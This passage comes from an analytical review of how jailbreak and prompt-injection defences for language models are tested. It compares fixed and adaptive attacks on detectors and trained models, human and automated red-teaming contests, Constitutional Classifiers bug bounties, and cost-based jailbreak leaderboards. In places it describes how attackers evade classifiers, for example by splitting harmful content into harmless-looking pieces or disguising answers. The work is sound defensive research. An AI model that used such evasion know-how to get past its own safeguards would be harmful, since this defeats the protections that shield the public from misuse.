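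PIGuard resisted best, but it roughly halved the number of user tasks the agent completed. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep even their small advantage at an acceptable false positive rate. In Liu's comparison, which held false positives to 1%, PIGuard missed nearly all the AgentDojo attacks.

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed test couldn't distinguish a good defence from none. The built-in attack never succeeded, even on the unprotected model, so every defence had a perfect score. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios both without a defence and with PromptGuard.

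### People against automated attackers

More than 500 people took part in the researchers' competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges. Participants could watch the agent's actions after each attempt, and they beat every challenge without knowing which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the automated search in 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because many of them attempted each scenario and the search had a single run of up to 800 queries. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

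Success rates per attempt are harder to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who tried each challenge and how often they resubmitted prompts that had already worked, since shorter successful prompts earned more points.

Automated attackers have improved since then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They broke every model, with success rates per attempt from 0.5% to 8.5%, and a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) then trained an OpenAI model to attack other models and ran it on the same scenarios.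 It succeeded far more often than the human participants had, although the researchers note that people may still find kinds of attack it misses.

*Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports a similar advantage for another automated attacker, which succeeded on its first attempt in 28.6% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with an average of 1.0% for people. That average includes beginners, so it is a poor measure of how experts perform.

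OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. The model then resisted all the stored human attacks from the competition, but new attacks from GPT-Red still succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. The stored attacks were therefore no longer useful for measuring the model's remaining weaknesses. The 4% rate is a large improvement on earlier OpenAI models, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so a different attacker might succeed more often.

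### Narrow tests and misleading scores

Some defences look good only because their developers tested them on too few tasks. Jia and colleagues found that the developers of StruQ and a related method, SecAlign, had measured attack success mainly with a single injected instruction. They tested both again with injected tasks of many kinds, and scored each attack by how well the model carried out the attacker's task:

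| Defence and test | Existing automated attack | Same attack, adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ, language tasks | 80% | 100% |
| StruQ, exam questions | 88% | 100% |
| SecAlign, language tasks | 24% | 46% |
| SecAlign, exam questions | 72% | 88% |

The samples were small, with 50 cases for the language tasks and 25 for the exam questions. Even so, most of StruQ's apparent robustness disappeared before anyone adapted the attack. Adapting an attack doesn't always help, since a simpler handmade one did slightly worse against SecAlign after the researchers adapted it.

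The choice of baseline had also hidden a loss of usefulness. The developers had reported that their defences kept the model as useful as before, because the defended and undefended models did about equally well when each was compared with a much older model. When Jia and colleagues compared the defended models directly with the undefended one, a judge preferred StruQ's answers only 22% of the time and SecAlign's 36%.

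Jia and colleagues object to judging detectors by AUROC alone. PromptGuard had an AUROC of 0.92 on the language tasks but flagged 89% of the harmless inputs. Attention Tracker, which did well in Gupta and Tembey's comparison, had an AUROC of 1.00 on the exam questions but missed 69% of the attacks because its threshold was in the wrong place.

Adaptive attacks did more damage than fixed ones. Attention Tracker missed between 66% and 100% of them, depending on the test and how much of the input the attacker could change. When the attacker was most restricted, every attack it missed worked on the model, whereas fewer than half of the missed injections worked in Biswas's test of fixed attacks. An adaptive attacker tries both to evade the detector and to make the injection work, so the miss rate no longer overstates the danger.

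### Old and new attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind's study shows how quickly a saved set of attacks can go out of date. Google trained Gemini 2.5 partly on attacks that had worked on earlier versions. Shi and colleagues then tested it on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These had succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0, but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

They next developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, using three automated methods. Each attack had to extract a passport number from conversations that the attacker hadn't seen:

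| Where the attacker writes | Attack method | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar entry | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar entry | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar entry | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average of the six attack success rates fell from 89% to 42%, so the training helped a good deal. But an attacker can choose the best method, and for calendar entries the best method worked nearly as well as before. A developer who had tried only Beam Search would have reported that the training had worked completely. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may be why the improvement was smaller for calendar entries.

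The 18% and the 94.6% don't measure quite the same thing, because the saved prompts covered five tools and several kinds of private data. Still, Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had tested it only with the saved prompts.

The researchers also tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0 with the same three methods. In 16 of the 24 comparisons, attacking the defended model did at least as well as reusing attacks developed on the undefended one, and in the other eight the reused attacks did better. The researchers suspect that the defences in those eight cases gave the search poor feedback without removing the weakness, much as gradient masking does in image models. A developer should therefore run both kinds of attack and report whichever does better.

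One simple defence held up fairly well. When the model was warned after the outside material not to reveal private information, TAP's success on calendar entries fell to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. With both the warning and the training, it fell to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning could stop users from sharing their own data on purpose, and that it may not work against multi-step attacks. The training did not noticeably reduce Gemini's general abilities, so making a model more robust doesn't always make it less accurate.

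### A check of outputs in ordinary code

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) reported a defence that an adaptive attacker never beat. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing. They put three secrets, including an access token, into a model's hidden instructions, and an automated attacker tried to extract them. In each round, it sent ten prompts, received the replies and revised its most successful attempts.

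The researchers tested nine configurations, including one with no defence and one with every defence except the output check. The other seven gave these results:

| Defence | Rounds until a severe leak |
|---|---|
| Screening of inputs by fixed rules and a second model | 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| Stated priority for the developer's instructions | 247 |
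| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |
| Check of outputs in ordinary code | None in 500 |
| All of these together | None in 500 |

None of these defences had a severe leak in the first 25 rounds, so a short test would have made them all look reasonably safe. In longer tests, only the two configurations with the output check had no leaks at all. The researchers tested both configurations in three runs of 500 rounds each. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000.

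The output check compares each reply with the hidden instructions and blocks the reply if it contains any part of them. This is much easier than judging whether a reply is harmful, because the developer can list the secrets in advance and a program can search a reply for them exactly. Prompts that get the model to reveal a secret don't affect how the program searches for it.

No similar list exists for harmful answers. The same chemistry may be harmless in a textbook summary and dangerous in a set of instructions, and either can be worded in many ways. A developer therefore needs a trained model to classify answers by their meaning, and an attacker can look for inputs that it misclassifies. This harder problem applies to Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers even though they check outputs too.

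The result of zero leaks is less impressive than it sounds, because the defence and the test detected leaks in nearly the same way, by looking for exact text from the hidden instructions. If the model revealed a secret in reworded or encoded form, the defence would let it through and the test wouldn't count it as a leak. Zero leaks was almost guaranteed as long as the code worked. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that some disclosures got past exact matching in the agents it studied, while a stricter check also blocked legitimate work.

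The scoring also makes the other defences look slightly worse than they were. When every defence except the output check was used together, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, but none scored above 0.10. A leaked secret would have scored at least 0.30, so these leaks contained only the assistant's name or fragments of its instructions. By the researchers' own measure, these defences also protected all three secrets.

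Ordinary code can enforce rules about actions as well. Nasr and colleagues left defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent sets its plan before it reads any outside material, out of their tests. Attacks were certain to fail in most of their scenarios because nothing in an email could change the plan. However, such an agent can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads. According to Singh and Srinivasa, an agent completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it.

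### How far the objections weaken the results

Nasr and colleagues gave their automated search the detector scores, which a company would normally keep secret. The scores probably made the search more effective, so its success rates may be higher than an attacker who sees only the final result would achieve. But the people in the competition beat every challenge without the scores, and attackers can get an open detector's scores by running their own copy.

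A later experiment measured what an attacker loses without any feedback. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested a defence that covers both inputs and outputs on 100 harmful requests:

| Attacker | Requests that succeeded without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Uses fixed prompts | 33 | 11 |
| Makes new attacks but never sees the replies | 70 | 41 |
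| Makes new attacks and adapts to the replies | 72 | 48 |

Hiding the replies protected only seven more requests. Most of the difference between 11 and 48 came from new attacks, which an operator can't prevent by keeping scores secret. The defence still helped against every attacker, but it stopped two thirds of the fixed attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and only one third of the adaptive ones.

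Another objection is that the attackers had ample computing power. Nasr and colleagues accept this because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much work it would take. Their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 on a highly successful attack against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. The assumption of ample computing power therefore matters less than it might seem, although an operator can't work out the cost of an attack from its success rate alone.

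The results for the twelve defences also can't be used to rank them, because the researchers used different tests, models and attacks. MetaSecAlign's 96% and Circuit Breakers' 100%, for example, don't establish that MetaSecAlign is better. Even without a common scale, the results show that each defence failed under at least one attack that its own evaluation had missed.

Studies that use a common test find the same pattern, but the gap is often smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences. Average attack success rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on one small open model, and by 11.5 percentage points on another. *PIArena* (2026) found that adaptive attacks did significantly better than fixed ones against nearly all the defences it tested.

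Some defences still let few attacks through after attackers adapt. In *AutoDojo* (2026), adaptive attacks more than doubled the success rate against a defence called DRIFT, but only from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o mini and from 0.3% to 1.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5. These results support the usual conclusion that fixed tests overstate robustness, but not the stronger claim that every defence is close to useless.

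Detectors may also be worth having for the casual attempts they stop. Nasr and colleagues call them "useful—but limited" for this reason, and most of the real misuse Talos found was simple. But developers have to check this benefit too. AgentDojo's built-in attack had been public for more than a year, yet PromptGuard reduced its success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 30% to 26%, and Model Armor only to 28%. PIGuard stopped the attack completely, but it also made the agent fail at many tasks it could otherwise have done. An operator who mainly expects casual attacks can reasonably use a fixed test to choose a detector, provided the test also counts the tasks the detector interrupts.

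## Measuring robustness by the attacker's effort

Skilled attackers eventually get past almost every defence for language models, so knowing which defences broke does little to show which are better. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes two years of testing with most of the leading AI companies. His team jailbroke every model it tested, but successful attacks became much harder to develop. Recording only whether each model was broken would not have shown that improvement.

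The alternative is to measure how many attempts, hours or dollars a successful attack takes. A developer then has to decide what counts as success and which unit of effort to use.

### Universal jailbreaks and the discovery rate

*Constitutional Classifiers* defines a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in one field and draws out detailed, specific answers. Anthropic focuses on these because an untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell whether an answer was right.

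If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a good answer at each step of a ten-step project, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The 60% matches the best result in Anthropic's first bug-bounty programme, where one participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, but in the programme more than 30 reports succeeded on one question and only four on another.

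For their later tests, Cunningham and colleagues count high-risk vulnerabilities. These are attacks that answer more than five of eight questions, each at least half as well as a model without safeguards would. Their main measure of robustness is:

*vulnerability discovery rate = high-risk vulnerabilities found ÷ thousands of red-teaming queries*

Dividing by the number of queries makes it possible to compare programmes of different sizes. Cunningham and colleagues exclude participants who had 5% or fewer of their queries refused, since they may not have been red-teaming.

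Queries still vary in how much effort they take, but a careless query lowers the discovery rate as much as a careful one. In the most recent programme, participants sent about 114 queries an hour, so many were probably quick variations on earlier ones.

### A 95% block rate and a break in six days

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the first programme. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's, though nine contained answers to more than six of the questions. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, the best reports mostly exploited the scoring, for example with very long answers that gained points by sheer volume.

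One report seemed to answer every question, but this was because a software error let the system keep sending text for a short time after the classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error, because the classifier had made the right decision.

Anthropic then tested its improved classifiers on about 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system of this type for a week. The 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions together held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours.

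For five days, nobody answered all eight questions. Four participants did so on the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Nobody could have predicted from the earlier block rate of over 95% how long the system would last. The discovery rate also depends heavily on what counts as success. It was about 0.003 per thousand chats for the universal jailbreak alone, and 0.013 for all four successes.

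The attackers' work was easier in the demonstration because they got immediate feedback from an automated grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week.

### The fixed data behind the 2026 design

Further attacks on the 2025 design revealed two general weaknesses. Attackers could spread harmful content across pieces that looked harmless, or have the model disguise its answer. Cunningham and colleagues responded with the exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with its prompt. It needed about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, so they looked for a design that needed less.

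To choose a detector, the researchers used about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, all by people whose attacks were not in the classifiers' training data. They set each detector to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

The best linear probe, which reads every layer of the guarded model, let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. It did better than a small separate classifier and nearly as well as a classifier about three times that size. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than the small classifier's scores did, so the probe could catch more of what the larger classifier missed. When the system ran the larger classifier only on exchanges the probe flagged, it still did better than that classifier alone, with about a hundredth of the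 compute.

The fixed data also guided the probe's training. A probe has to score an answer as the model writes it, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges might begin with the same harmless paragraph, with only one becoming harmful later. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%, even though nothing in it is harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the error on each token by the exponential of the token's current score. A token with a score of −4 then counts about a thousandth as much as one with a score of 3, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens to keep a single odd word from triggering a refusal. Each change reduced the attack success rate on the fixed data, and using both reduced it further.

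These results slightly overstate performance, because the researchers used the same exchanges to choose each detector's weight and to calculate the reported score. This probably made little difference for the best pair, since equal weights did almost as well. More seriously, the data contained no attacks adapted to the new combination.

### Four systems under attack

Cunningham and colleagues then reported red-teaming results for four systems. The last column is an exact Poisson interval, calculated from their counts:

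| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

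The design in the last row, which did best on the fixed data, also had the lowest discovery rate. It refused only 0.05% of real traffic during a month-long trial and needed less than a twentieth of the extra compute used by the system in the first row. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The intervals show how little a few discoveries reveal about the underlying rate. For the newest system, the upper limit is the rate at which one discovery or none would have only a 2.5% chance. If *m* is the expected number of discoveries, then:

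*e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.025, so m ≈ 5.57*

Dividing the upper limit by 198 thousand queries gives a rate of 0.028 per thousand. At the lower limit, the chance of one or more discoveries is 2.5%, which gives *m* ≈ 0.025 and a rate of 0.0001 per thousand. The true rate could therefore be more than five times the measured one, or a small fraction of it.

### Did the fixed data pick the most robust system?

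Only the last two systems can be used to test this directly, because the fixed data was used to compare their components. If both had the same true discovery rate, we would expect the six vulnerabilities to be split between them in proportion to the number of queries on each. The newer system would then have one or none of the six about 51% of the time, so the result is not meaningful evidence of a difference. Anthropic would need between seven and eight million queries on each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the measured one.

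There is better evidence that exchange classifiers improved on the older design. The three systems that use them had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this favourable would occur about 4.5% of the time. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison pools different systems and was chosen after the results were known. The idea for exchange classifiers came from studying how attackers had beaten the earlier system, not from a score on fixed data.

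The programmes also differed in other ways. The four systems protected three different models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this makes little difference because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the last two programmes, Anthropic replaced half of the questions, gave participants sample questions with scoring guides, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped attackers. But Anthropic also paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting partial successes.

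Discovery times rank the systems differently. The participant who found the newest system's one known vulnerability reported that it took 30 hours. The average was 33 hours for the two-stage system and higher for the single exchange classifier, whose one universal jailbreak took 100 hours. The newest system is therefore the weakest of these three by average time, though it is the strongest of all four by shortest time. The shortest time favours a system with only one known vulnerability, because a second might have taken less time to find.

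The discovery rate also depends on who the attackers are. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools, and the rate doesn't count their success. The results support the claim that the new design needs much less compute, but they can't show that it is more robust than the system it replaced.

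### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

Money is a common unit for comparing models from different companies. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Security Leaderboard* how FAR.AI calculated its prices. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. From the more than 100 million possible combinations, they drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

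Testing every combination on every harmful request would have been too expensive, so the researchers dropped weak combinations early. In each of five fields, testing had three stages:

1. They tried the combination on eight requests and continued if it worked on at least half.
2. They tried it on another 24 requests, with the same requirement.
3. They tried it on the full set of 72 requests and called it universal if it worked on at least 75%.

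An answer counted as harmful only if three automated graders all scored it highly enough. Compared with human judgements, the graders wrongly accepted 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. The number of jailbreaks is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

In July 2026, random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dividing total spending by these counts gives an average cost of $58 and $278 per jailbreak, respectively. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says the $58 attack works in every field, but Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak if it is universal in any one field. Their random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four main models.

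Real attackers need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first. They assume that the attacker screens each combination on eight requests, then tests the promising ones on about 100 to be reasonably sure that they are reliable:

*cost ≈ price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried before a success*

The estimate includes an adjustment for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other. The results by field were:

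| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

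When the researchers found no combination that worked, they calculated the cost as if they had found three. The same reasoning gives an upper limit on a detector's miss rate after a test with no misses. Even if 1,000 random combinations all fail, an attacker might need only about 330 tries on average to find one that works. The $14,200 is therefore a lower limit on the cost of this kind of search.

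The prices depend on the assumed search strategy. With different screening rules, the median price across fields ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the order of the models never changed, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

Timm and colleagues report robustness as a price, but they left out adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to the model's replies. Running such a search on so many combinations would have cost too much. They say that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop working. The leaderboard is therefore less convincing evidence that the two strongest models are robust than that the two weakest are vulnerable.

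The red-teamer's 500 combinations show how much skill helps, even when the attacker doesn't adapt to a particular model. Of these, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random combinations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Random search still identified the same weak fields, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between random and expert success rates across the ten pairs of model and field for these two models. A random test of known techniques can therefore show a developer where to start repairs, even if it greatly underestimates how easily an expert could jailbreak the model.

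### What a price leaves out

A jailbreak can cost much more to find than to use. If someone spends $14,200 on a search and shares the result with 1,000 people, the average cost is about $14 per person, although most of them pay nothing. A developer who expects attackers to share their discoveries has to consider what the most capable searcher can afford, not what the average user can.

FAR.AI's figures cover only the fees for querying the models, not the attacker's time or the risk of a ban. A beginner without FAR.AI's toolkit might have to spend much more. The estimate can also fall without any change to the defence. It halves if the fee per request halves, and it drops if better tools reduce the number of combinations an attacker has to try.

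Whether a price is high enough depends on who might pay it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 available. Such a person could afford the $14,200 search. The true cost may be far higher, since $14,200 is only a lower limit, but that figure doesn't show that a lone attacker couldn't afford it.

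Clymer and colleagues propose a way to turn red-teaming hours into an estimate of risk. Red-teamers record how long they need to get each harmful request answered, with extra time added whenever they would have lost an account. The model then assumes that safeguards delay an attacker without otherwise changing the project:

*chance of success with safeguards after (working time + evasion time) = chance without safeguards after working time alone*

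Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers for a project and asks for five a day, so the project takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 30 days, the attacker needs 50 days for the same chance of success. If 40% of would-be attackers persist for 20 days but only 5% for 50, the safeguards cut the number who persist long enough by a factor of eight. Safeguards that add only two days will stop hardly anyone.

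These numbers are invented, and Clymer and colleagues stress that real estimates would be highly uncertain. But the calculation shows why the significance of 30 hours of red-teaming depends on the attacker, since it could be a serious obstacle to someone who wants to save an afternoon's work but a minor one to someone prepared to spend a year. A shared universal jailbreak would also cut the 30 days to almost nothing for everyone who has it, unless the developer repairs the safeguards in time.

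### Repairing a filter after a break

A developer who accepts that attackers will find jailbreaks can try to block each one quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on six jailbreak methods. They gave a defence one successful example of each and had a language model write up to 1,000 similar attacks per method. They then retrained a prompt filter on these attacks and on harmless prompts, and adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate the same.

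The retrained filter reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. Retraining without the generated examples left an average attack success rate of 12%, compared with about 1.3% when the full number was used.

However, the researchers had chosen the altered versions in advance, so nobody adapted an attack to the repaired filter. Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the repair method might design attacks to exploit it. Their results show that a developer can block close variants of a known attack, but they do not measure how long an attacker would need to find a new one.

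*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-updating filter that the security company Sangfor has used in production since April 2026. The system looks for attacks and harmful topics that the current filter misses. After a person confirms a new threat, it writes about 4,000 training examples, concentrates on those the filter gets wrong, and trains a new version. It releases the new version if the F1 score is at least 95% on the new threat and hasn't dropped by more than five points on any earlier one.

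A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over. Ming and colleagues keep the human check partly because attackers then find it harder to plant false training data.

These times start when someone notices the threat, and some attacks may go unnoticed for weeks. A threat counts as dealt with once the new filter passes a fixed test, so the figure of 14 doesn't measure how soon an attacker could get around that filter. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, not long conversations.

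A simple model shows how fast repair can compensate for imperfect robustness. Let the repair time include the time needed to notice the jailbreak, and suppose that attackers start searching again after each repair:

*share of time exposed = repair time ÷ (search time + repair time)*

| Search time | Repair time | Share of time exposed | Breaks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 12 days | 17% | 5.1 |
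| 60 days | 6 days | 9% | 5.5 |
| 120 days | 12 days | 9% | 2.8 |

Halving the repair time reduces exposure as much as doubling the search time. Against an attacker whose project needs months of help, the two improvements may be about equally useful, although the attacker keeps any answers obtained before the repair. Against an attacker who can do the damage in one session, the number of breaks matters more. Doubling the search time roughly halves that number, but faster repair doesn't reduce it.

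Clymer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a simulation. In their example, the risk exceeds the acceptable level three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a developer who responds within one month is fast enough. A month would be too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem. Peng and colleagues also consider rapid repair insufficient on its own when a single harmful answer could do great damage.

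Rapid repair also depends on the developer learning about the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues propose that red-teamers keep searching after release, watch public forums, and buy jailbreaks on black markets. Independent researchers could help, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that these researchers have no safe and reliable way to report what they find, even though companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.
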